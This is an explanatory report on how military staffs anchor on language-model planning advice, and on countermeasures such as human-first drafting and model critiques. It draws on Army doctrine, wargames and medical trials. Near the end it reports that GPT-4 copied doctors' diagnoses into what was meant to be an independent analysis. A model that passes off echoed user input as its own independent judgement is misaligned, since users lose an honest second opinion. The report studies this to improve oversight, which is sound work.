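# Human-first planning and cognitive forcing: countermeasures to anchoring on AI advice in military staffs

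## How staffs plan with language models, and what anchoring on their advice means

A military staff is the group of officers who analyse a mission and prepare plans for a commander to decide on. American staffs now do part of that work with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can draft a plausible plan in minutes. Officers who read the draft before forming their own view may anchor on it, meaning that they stay close to it even where it is wrong. One countermeasure is human-first planning, in which people write their own plan before they see the model's. Another is cognitive forcing, which adds steps to a task to make people think before they accept an answer. Most of the evidence for both comes from doctors and from volunteers in online experiments, so it is unclear how well it applies to a staff writing a plan.

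### Seven steps and a river

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step method that runs from receipt of the mission to the written order. It is still the primary planning process for division staffs, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat that draws on Army trainers' observations of division exercises. The method centers on the course of action (COA), a candidate plan for accomplishing the mission. A valid COA must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others.

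Take an invented case. A brigade, a few thousand soldiers, has 48 hours to cross a river and seize ground on the far bank, so that the rest of its division can attack from there. The river has two usable crossing sites. The northern one lies on a good road, in full view of enemy-held hills. Woods hide the southern one, but only a farm track leads to it. The brigade has bridging equipment for one site. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) takes a river crossing through all seven steps, and the brigade's version would go roughly like this:

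1. Receipt of mission. The staff gathers maps, terrain studies and intelligence on the river, and divides up the time. As a rule the commander leaves at least two-thirds of it to subordinate units, which gives the brigade staff 16 of the 48 hours to produce an order.
2. Mission analysis. Officers study how ground and weather will affect movement, and predict where the enemy will put obstacles. They also write the criteria for judging COAs later on, such as expected casualties or hours needed to get the first battalion across.
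3. COA development. Here the candidate plans come into being, each with a crossing site, an order of units and a timeline. COA 1 might cross in the north at dawn behind smoke, COA 2 in the south by night. COA 3 might fake a crossing in the north while the brigade goes over in the south.
4. COA analysis. The staff wargames each COA move by move, with an intelligence officer playing the enemy. A bridge fails, the current quickens, enemy fire closes the site: what then?
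5. COA comparison. The staff sets the COAs against the criteria, often in a decision matrix, a table that scores each COA on weighted criteria and adds up the scores.
6. COA approval. The commander picks a COA, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to step 3.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the approved COA into a written order.

The criteria come before the COAs because, according to the U.S. Army guide, setting them early helps to remove a source of bias from the later analysis and comparison. In the daily routine that the U.S. Army trainers typically see, however, staffs go straight from COA development to targeting and skip COA analysis. That means they skip the wargame, where they would most likely discover that a plan does not work, so a bad first draft may be challenged less than the seven steps suggest.

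### Where the model comes in

Military planners were trying out language models by early 2023. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) described a Marine Corps exercise with an experimental model named Hermes and warned that untrained users who relied on its output alone risked confirmation bias. Staffs have since begun using such tools in their daily work. Task & Purpose reported in March 2026 that the Army's doctrine writers had moved from CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, to commercial models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service.

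Some newer uses apply language models directly to courses of action (COAs). The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes trials of COA-GPT, experimental software for AI-supported planning. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, instructors and students have used language models to wargame COAs. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) offers this experiment as a model for the wider force. In a single-day scenario there, 32 students completed nine full turns, a fivefold increase, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

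Not every commander wants to use a language model for this step. Officers from Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division told the Modern War Institute that they had an AI tool write up an order from a transcript of the staff's discussion. But Bell says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models are "not good for developing course of action" because they do not understand three-dimensional space.

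When staffs first consult the model probably affects anchoring more than which tools they use. In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, Champion (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel, advises overworked staff officers to ask the model for an initial problem statement and an outline of the mission analysis briefing before the first planning session, and later for evaluation criteria. One sample prompt requests three COAs for the structure of a new command. Champion also tells officers to check the output as they would a junior officer's work, and says that none of this means outsourcing judgement. The workflow is still AI-first, meaning that people see the AI's output before or while they form a judgement. The main concern is the evaluation criteria, because the decision matrix is not much of an independent check if one model has drafted both the COAs and the criteria for scoring them.

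In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a language model in four planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and the vendor's usage data to study how they used it. Without being told to, the students used it mostly at the start, especially in mission analysis, and less as planning went on. They also used it mostly outside their own specialty. One artillery officer was much keener on the tool when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. The model therefore had most influence at the stage that frames all the others, and with the people least able to catch its mistakes. However, officers in small groups often just asked each other, and Chapa and Cantu worried that teams would use the model too little.

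*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives the fullest account from a working headquarters. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, worked with colleagues on a real campaign plan, using Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System on classified networks and other models through a service named Ask Sage. They asked the models to describe what the command is for. Each answer was orderly and defensible, but each failed at a different point, usually by putting one of the command's roles beneath another. Because generating a new framing took almost no effort, the planners produced several and looked at where each one failed. They then advised the commander to accept three separate roles and stop looking for a single scheme.

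Denzel contrasts that good use of the tool with a bad one. A model readily produces plans that give every objective a share, and this balance can hide the fact that nobody has chosen what matters most. Denzel reports having seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. This is one planner's testimony, with no comparison group, but it describes live planning rather than a classroom.

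### Four terms, one bad plan

Suppose the brigade's lead planner asks a model for a plan in the first hour. The draft has the brigade crossing at both sites at dawn, and it includes phases, timings and a paragraph on engineers. It reads well, but it requires two sets of bridging and the brigade has only one.

Anchoring is the influence that a value or proposal seen early has on later judgements. The staff can reject the draft and still anchor on it. Its officers might produce three courses of action (COAs) of their own: a double crossing with the main effort in the north, a double crossing with the main effort in the south, and a double crossing an hour later. If nobody draws up a plan based on a feint, the commander has to choose among three versions of the same idea. The COAs then fail the requirement to be distinguishable, even though the staff followed procedure.

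Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. For example, an engineer officer who knows how many bridges the brigade owns might not check a model's draft plan against that number, because the draft already has a paragraph on bridging. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review considers it plausible that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes the bias worse, but the studies it found did not test this directly.

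Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. In the example, the staff approves the double crossing, and at dawn one battalion is at a site with no bridge. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. Suppose the same draft also included a correct warning that forecast rain would turn the southern bank to mud. If the staff catches the bridging mistake and throws out the whole draft, it ignores that warning too and sends its tanks south, where they sink in the mud.

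These terms are easily confused, but the remedies differ. A checklist that forces the engineer to count bridges works against automation bias, but it will not produce the missing feint. Anchoring and automation bias are tendencies in people's judgement, whereas overreliance and underreliance are outcomes that a researcher can count only if the right answer is known. A medical test case comes with a diagnosis, but a plan mostly has no known right answer because, as Denzel says of campaign design, its most consequential judgements cannot be proven correct in advance. An experimenter can score only the checkable parts of a staff's plan, such as whether the bridges exist and the march times add up.

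A wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 closely resembled the river example. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, watched a team that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution. The first recommendation looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, they saw that the plan could not work. One member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team corrected course so late that it nearly lost the game.

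In this game, a period without the tool was not enough to keep the first recommendation from framing the discussion. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and another exercise they describe points partly the other way. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training worked out a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But neither they nor the model ever brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an obvious gap.

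Some of Donovan's problems were technical. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) lists weak computation and weak geospatial reasoning among generative AI's deficits. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might well have counted the resources correctly. But a player also deferred to a plan already known to be broken, and a better model would not obviously prevent that.

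### Forty-four physicians

Measuring the effect requires an experiment with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the reasoning.

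The physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician.

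These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the raw loss on the other three was about 23 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice to one group with the benefit of good advice to the other. The design also did not separate anchoring from automation bias, because physicians could open the recommendation whenever they liked.

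A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, suggests that experienced people are somewhat less swayed by wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read scans next to suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

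Like these physicians, staff officers are trained professionals who are short of time and free to use the tool or leave it. But a dozen officers work on one plan for hours, and any of them might notice the missing bridge. That ought to help, though the War College team was a group too. Half of the physicians' cases contained planted errors, which is a high rate. A staff with a better model would meet fewer errors and perhaps look less hard for them. The direction of the effect very likely carries over to planning, but the 14-point size does not.

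The effect seems to depend on how the advice is presented. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

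### Where a countermeasure can act

Between the brigade's first question to the model and the commander's decision, there are five places to intervene:

- Before access: the planners write down their own crossing plans before anyone opens the model, a rule known as human-first sequencing.
- At access: the model is available, but only after a delay, on request or once the planner has answered a question (steps of this kind are cognitive forcing functions), or only as a second opinion on a finished human draft.
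- In the output's format: the model returns several crossing plans in no order of preference, or attaches a warning to each.
- At comparison: the staff fixes its criteria and weights before it sees any COA, then scores the model's plan and its own in the same decision matrix.
- Across teams: a parallel cell, a separate planning team without access to the model, works on the same river, and the commander sees both results.

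## Recording a human judgement before seeing the AI's

Since 2019, several experiments have compared having people answer before they see the AI's output with showing them the output first, on tasks much smaller than writing a plan. People who answer first tend to agree with the AI a little less often. It is much less clear whether they end up more accurate, partly because people can also anchor on their own first answer.

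### What a written first answer changes

A planner who has to devise a river crossing from scratch must consider the road, the hills, the woods, the farm track and the bridging equipment, and may think of a feint along the way. Starting from the model's double crossing is easier, because the planner's job is then to decide whether the draft will do. The planner can do this conscientiously, correcting timings and moving engineers, without ever considering a different kind of plan.

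Once both plans exist, anyone can compare them. If the staff's plan crosses in the south by night and the model's plan crosses at both sites at dawn, the number of bridges comes up as soon as someone asks why they differ. Without a staff draft, the engineer's half-formed doubt about bridging may never become a disagreement. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the staff plans first. If the planners and the model pick the southern site separately, that is some evidence for it, but planners who pick it after reading the model's plan add very little.

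A written draft also shifts the burden of proof. In an AI-first workflow, the model's plan stands unless somebody objects. If the staff has already drafted its own plan, anyone who wants to replace it with the model's has to give a reason. This makes it harder for the staff to adopt the model's mistakes by default, but also harder for the staff to correct its own.

Merely withholding the model for a while, as the War College organisers did, is a weaker measure because it doesn't require anyone to write a draft.

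### Weight of advice

A recorded first answer also lets researchers measure how much the AI influenced someone, in a set-up they call a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, used a typical version in which participants made a prediction, read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. They rated their confidence both times, and a change in confidence can reveal influence even when the answer stays the same.

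For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the final answer moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the engineer officer estimates that the first battalion needs 10 hours to cross, sees the model's estimate of 6, and settles on 9. The weight of advice is (9 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.25, so the engineer moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model, and a weight of 1 means adopting its estimate. If the model's estimate had also been 10, the formula would divide by zero, which is appropriate because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

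People commonly give advice an average weight of 0.2 to 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), who cite studies from 1997 to 2009, long before language models. They treat this average as a mixture, since some people decline the advice, some adopt it whole and some compromise. If four officers estimate 10 hours and the model estimates 6, the average weight is 0.25 whether each officer moves one hour towards the model or three stay at 10 and one switches to 6. A commander would probably want to know which had happened.

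The weight also does not show whether moving was a good idea. For that someone has to know the right answer, and then *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* distinguishes four outcomes:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of underreliance) |

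A plan is not a number, so the ordinary formula can't be applied to it directly. A staff could instead break the plan into decisions, such as the crossing site, the hour, the order of units, the use of smoke, and whether to feint. If the staff's draft and the model's plan differ on eight such decisions, and the final plan follows the model on two of them, the share is 2/8, or 0.25 again. The ordinary formula still works for estimates inside the plan, such as hours or expected casualties.

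This would be a rough measure. Decisions in a plan depend on one another, so one change of mind might count as four if moving the crossing from north to south also changes the road, the timing and the need for smoke. The model's advice may also cover something the draft never addressed, and such additions need a separate count. A staff that saw the model's advice first has no draft to compare with its final plan. Studies of numerical answers have the same problem, and one way around it is to replace the missing first answer with the average answer of people who never saw the AI's. For plans, that would mean having other staffs solve the same problem without the model.

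### An early test with online volunteers

That workaround comes from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,156 estimated the risk that defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial, and another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 profiles. Some saw a statistical model's estimate along with each profile. Others, in the "Update" condition, made their own prediction first, then saw the model's estimate and predicted again.

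The Update format gave the best results of all those tested. On a scale where 0 is the performance of people without the model and 1 is the performance of the model alone, it scored 0.60 for defendants and 0.82 for loans, against 0.46 and 0.68 when people saw the estimate from the start. These gaps look large because the scale covers only the small difference between people without the model and the model alone. On the underlying accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, results improved from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans.

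Much of the benefit seems to have been practice. In Update, even the predictions participants made before seeing the model's estimate were better than those of people who never saw the model. This difference accounts for roughly 70% of Update's total improvement over unaided people in both tasks. Participants saw the model's estimate within seconds of committing to an answer, forty times, and apparently learned from it. A brigade staff writes far fewer plans and usually gets no quick comparison, so this part of the gain is unlikely to carry over.

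Answering first did not make people better at judging the advice. Whether or not they answered first, participants did not rely on the model more in cases where it was more accurate. In Update, participants even tended to rate the model as less accurate when it had predicted their cases better.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied professionals on a task close to their daily work. Earlier results with lay people were mixed. A study by Fogliato and others found no anchoring effect, while Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first.

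The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs a pet healthcare business, with a median of nine years' experience. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise. The output gave a likelihood for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. The researchers scored the answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists. To make the task hard, they favoured images on which those experts had disagreed.

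| | AI shown at once | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

\* Only findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the ground truth is most reliable.

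The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% line. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately marked 48% of findings as present when the AI's likelihood was just above the line, and 20% when it was just below. Those who answered first marked 40% and 25%. The X-rays on either side of the line cannot have differed much on average, but the red triangle appeared on only one side. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at the line as 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the output immediately and 11 points when they gave a provisional answer first, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

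The results on accuracy are weaker. Taken at face value, answering first raised accuracy by four points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by two where the AI was right. With those effects, answering first would raise average accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because the two figures it compares have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, and the experiment was too small to settle whether answering first improves accuracy.

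The anchoring was also uneven. The two groups marked nearly the same share of the AI's flags for findings that need immediate care, 67% and 65%, but the shares for less urgent findings were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but it is plausible that people think harder about what they know to be serious. This offers a military staff limited reassurance, because planners do not always know in advance that a detail, such as the number of bridging sets, is serious.

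Giving a provisional answer did not slow the radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals ranged from just over a minute to more than six. Yet those who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

### Anchoring on one's own draft

The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues put this at 5% of the cases in which the first answer and the AI disagreed. These radiologists agreed less often with the AI's wrong flags because they ignored nearly all of its advice, right or wrong.

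Much of the AI advice they ignored was correct. Judged by the experts' majority vote, their final answers were correct on 90% of findings and the AI's on 94%, and the two matched on 89%. Each answer was a yes or a no, so exactly one was right wherever they differed. The figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of those cases.

Radiologists could see where they disagreed with the AI, as human-first sequencing intends, but they rarely took a second look. Many spent little time on the AI's output once they had answered. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted one in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the group that had the AI from the start. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption, and they cite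 older research showing that people are reluctant to reverse a decision.

Psychologists had seen the same thing with human advisers. *Receiving other people's advice* reports experiments in which people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and more knowledgeable people discounted the advice more. Participants also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. Yaniv et al. (2012) add that people who already hold an opinion become more accurate after hearing others, but less than they could. Such people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight, so asking a model for more critiques of a finished draft may not increase the total weight the staff give them.

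Because of the effect of distance, a staff may discount a valuable suggestion from the model. Suppose the staff's own draft is a plain crossing in the north, and this time the model suggests a feint there and a real crossing in the south. The suggestion is valuable because it differs so much from the draft, but that difference also makes the staff likely to give it little weight. Human-first sequencing therefore protects an unusual idea if the staff already had it, but may lead the staff to dismiss one that comes from the model.

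### Lay people and family doctors

The largest medical comparison of the two orders had 776 participants. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming, in free text, up to three possible diagnoses for a photographed skin condition. Each person judged 12 images. The AI was right on exactly 10 of them for lay people and on an average of 9.5 for physicians.

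The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI output and one of two orders. The output was a prediction with just a confidence level, or the prediction with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. In the human-first order, people diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI. In the AI-first order, they diagnosed it with the AI and then reconsidered without it. Everyone made two decisions per image, so extra thinking time could not explain a difference between the groups.

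Answering before seeing the AI's judgement made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first scored 0.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who did so scored 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0). The interval for physicians is too wide to rule out a useful effect in either direction.

The main finding was instead about deference. Xu and colleagues called a participant deferential if their final answers were correct only on images that the AI had also got right. When the AI came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher among lay people and 19.0 points higher among physicians who read the language model's explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia and MIT both presented the effect as established. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department,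 Columbia DBMI, describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when the suggestion came first. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that people given the explanation first tend to become more deferential.

The preprint's tables support a weaker claim, because neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, experience and other traits. For physicians with language-model explanations, the gap shrank to 12 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 29. This is unsurprising with 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, or about 19 in each.

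The measure is also crude, because it depends on the two or three images that the AI got wrong, and a person can miss those without deferring to the AI. Physicians working alone put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so a physician who ignored the AI completely could easily miss all of these images and be counted as deferential. The lay results point in the same direction for all four kinds of output, so order probably has some effect. They do not establish its size, and for physicians even the direction is uncertain.

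In the same experiment, when participants who had seen the AI's output first reconsidered without it, their accuracy hardly changed. Closing the model after everyone on a staff has read its plan probably does little to restore independent judgement.

The family doctors who had answered first were also quite willing to change their minds. Their accuracy rose by about 21 points once they saw the AI's advice, whereas the veterinary radiologists barely revised their answers. The most likely reason is that the radiologists were specialists in a task they did well, while the family doctors mostly got theirs wrong on their own and presumably knew it. This fits the older finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more. In a staff, an engineer may well defend an engineering estimate too stubbornly, while an artillery officer filling in as logistics planner may give way too easily.

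### How much of this holds for a plan

Recording a judgement first seems to make people go along with an AI less often, by a few percentage points in the radiology experiment, and it leaves a record of what they thought beforehand. It does not reliably improve the final answer, because people who have answered first are no better at telling good advice from bad. A staff that drafts first should expect to copy fewer of the model's mistakes but also to miss more of its good suggestions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is wrong where the staff would have been right, and on how serious those mistakes are. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a single mistake, such as a wrong count of bridges, can lead to the loss of a battalion.

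The experiments may understate the benefit of drafting first. In the radiology task, all 33 findings were listed on the screen, so participants saw every finding even if the AI didn't mention it. A military staff has to invent its options, and reading a model's draft in the first hour can keep the staff from thinking of an option such as a feint. The physicians' free-text task is a little closer to a staff's work, but the answer was still a name from a known list of diseases.

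They probably also understate how firmly people hold on to their own work. A provisional X-ray reading takes one person a minute or two, whereas a crossing plan takes a dozen officers several hours, and a colonel may have praised it before the model's version arrives. The finding that answering first takes no extra time does not carry over to military planning either, because a staff that sees the AI's plan first can skip most of the drafting.

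Military planning has one advantage over diagnosis here because the MDMP calls for several COAs. The staff can consider the model's plan as another candidate without abandoning its own draft. It could also record why it rejects the model's advice on any major point. Fogliato and colleagues propose something similar for radiologists who disagree with the AI on a critical finding, but they meant it for people who see the AI's output from the start, and they did not test it.

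## Using the model as a second opinion on a human draft

In the main trial of AI as a second opinion, doctors who made their own diagnoses first scored about the same overall as doctors who saw the AI's answer first. But the AI often copied the doctors' diagnoses into what should have been an independent analysis, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. A staff can prevent this by having the model analyze the problem before showing it the draft.

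### Critique, independent answer and synthesis

Suppose the brigade staff has drafted a plain crossing in the north, at dawn and behind smoke. It could then use the model in any of these ways:

- Critique: the model gets the draft and looks for faults. It might notice that the smoke will run out before the last battalion is over.
- Independent answer: the model gets the same order, maps and equipment list as the staff, but not the draft, and writes its own plan. The officers then compare the two.
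- Synthesis: the model gets both plans and writes up where they agree and disagree, with comments on each point.

A critique is quick to read and leaves the staff's plan in place, but it mostly addresses what is already in the draft. If the draft proposes a northern crossing, a model can find five faults in it and never suggest a feint. An independent plan might include one, but the officers then have to read a second plan and work out the differences themselves. A synthesis saves them that work, but they have to trust the model to compare its own plan fairly with theirs.

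### Critics before language models

The idea of having a computer critique a human's proposal is decades old. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) described programs that review a decision or course of action after the user proposes it, pointing out risks and alternatives.

Some of the best early evidence comes from hospital laboratories, where technologists identify antibodies in patients' blood. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study from the 1990s, which the journal put online much later. In the study, 32 certified technologists each used one of two versions of a program. One version completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologists' own analysis as they worked. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that did parts of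 the analysis for them.

A second experiment, reported in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), compared the critic with no computer help. Technologists who had the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases. They also did better on a case that the program was not fully competent to handle, although this was only a trend. The researchers' explanation was that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. Similarly, an engineer who has just counted the bridging sets is well placed to notice that the model has miscounted them.

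The antibody program gave comments during the work as well as at the end. A staff would come closest to this by asking the model for a critique after each step of the MDMP, so that a mistake in the mission analysis can be caught while it is still easy to fix.

Military researchers have also built software that critiques plans. Irandoust and Boury-Brisset (2005), in *Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments*, list several such systems, including one that checked air campaign plans for completeness and feasibility. Another, built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, critiqued hastily prepared COAs for ground combat. *Disciple-COA*, a paper on that system, describes an experiment at an Army laboratory in which experts with no experience building such software quickly taught it to critique COAs correctly. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the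 Battlefield*, report that the same laboratory tried out a decision aid for brigade planning that also started from a high-level COA. These projects show that software can usefully check a COA, but they don't show whether such checks reduce anchoring.

Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, divides critiquing systems into analytical and comparative critics. Analytical critics check the user's solution against rules and constraints, and can work with partial knowledge. For example, one can detect that a plan uses two bridges when only one is available, without being able to plan the crossing itself. Comparative critics solve the problem themselves and point out the differences. Irandoust warns that this can confuse users when very different solutions are equally valid, as is common in military planning, and may lead them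 to make their work more like the computer's.

The same language model can check a draft and write a whole plan. But its answer can change depending on who wrote the plan and how sure they are of it. The older programs had an advantage here, because a fixed rule about bridging produces the same warning regardless of either.

### Seventy clinicians and a customised GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of a language model as a second opinion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the trial recruited 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and more than half still in training. The tool was GPT-4 with detailed instructions and no retraining.

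In the AI-second group, doctors first diagnosed a written case with their usual references, such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool. The tool had instructions to analyse the case independently and then produce a synthesis, a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The doctors then had to keep or revise their answers. In the AI-first group, doctors pasted in only the case and saw the AI's analysis before they answered, with the synthesis available afterwards. Both groups had access to an independent answer, a critique and a synthesis, so the trial compares the order of work rather than the three designs.

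Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. Physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The 19-point grading scale covered the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
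| Doctors who gave the AI only the required input | 11% | 33% |

Doctors in the AI-second group scored 75% using conventional resources alone, before they consulted the AI, so both orders helped. The three-point gap between the orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, and it cannot rule out a smaller one. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the AI-second group's improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

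The AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, scoring 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This counts against human-first planning, since these decisions are the part of a diagnosis most like choosing a COA. Even so, a second opinion raised scores on them by 14.9 points over the doctors' unaided answers (6.0 to 23). Scores went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

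The most likely reason AI first did so well is that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors were. Working alone, it averaged 87%. The abstract gives 90%, which matches the median of 89.5% in the paper's discussion, but the doctors' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. When the AI scores that much higher than unaided doctors, those who anchor on its answer will usually do better. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, so their trial is a poor guide to what happens when a model makes a confident mistake, such as recommending a plan that needs two bridges when the brigade has only one.

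The AI-second group took 57 seconds longer on average, a modest difference that could be due to chance but probably understates the extra time needed to follow the procedure properly. The main analysis included six participants, all in the AI-second group, who departed from the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers or by not starting a new conversation for each case. Excluding them raises the AI-second average to 723 seconds, which is 92 seconds (about 15%) longer than the AI-first average, and that difference is statistically significant.

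Doctors in the AI-second group also used what they read to revise their answers, whereas the veterinary radiologists hardly changed their provisional ones. Even the 14 doctors who never asked the tool a follow-up question all changed something. The doctors had to choose between keeping and revising an answer, with the disagreements laid out in a table, and this may have prompted them to reconsider, which the radiologists seldom did. The doctors also had more room to improve.

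### An analysis that was not independent

Transcripts from the trial suggested that the doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. The AI had instructions to work through the case before considering the doctor's input, but that input was already in the conversation. A language model generates each word from all the text in the conversation, so telling it to ignore part of that text for now does little to prevent that influence.

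To measure the problem, Everett and colleagues sampled 58 cases from two of the six vignettes, half from each group. They counted how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis. This happened in 48% of AI-second cases, where the model had the doctor's answers. For comparison, they matched doctors' answers with analyses from the AI-first group, which the model had written without any doctor's input, and the figure was 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

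The sample is small. The 3% is one case out of 29, and the 48% is 14. Two vignettes are too few to expect the same rates elsewhere, but the gap is hard to explain by chance.

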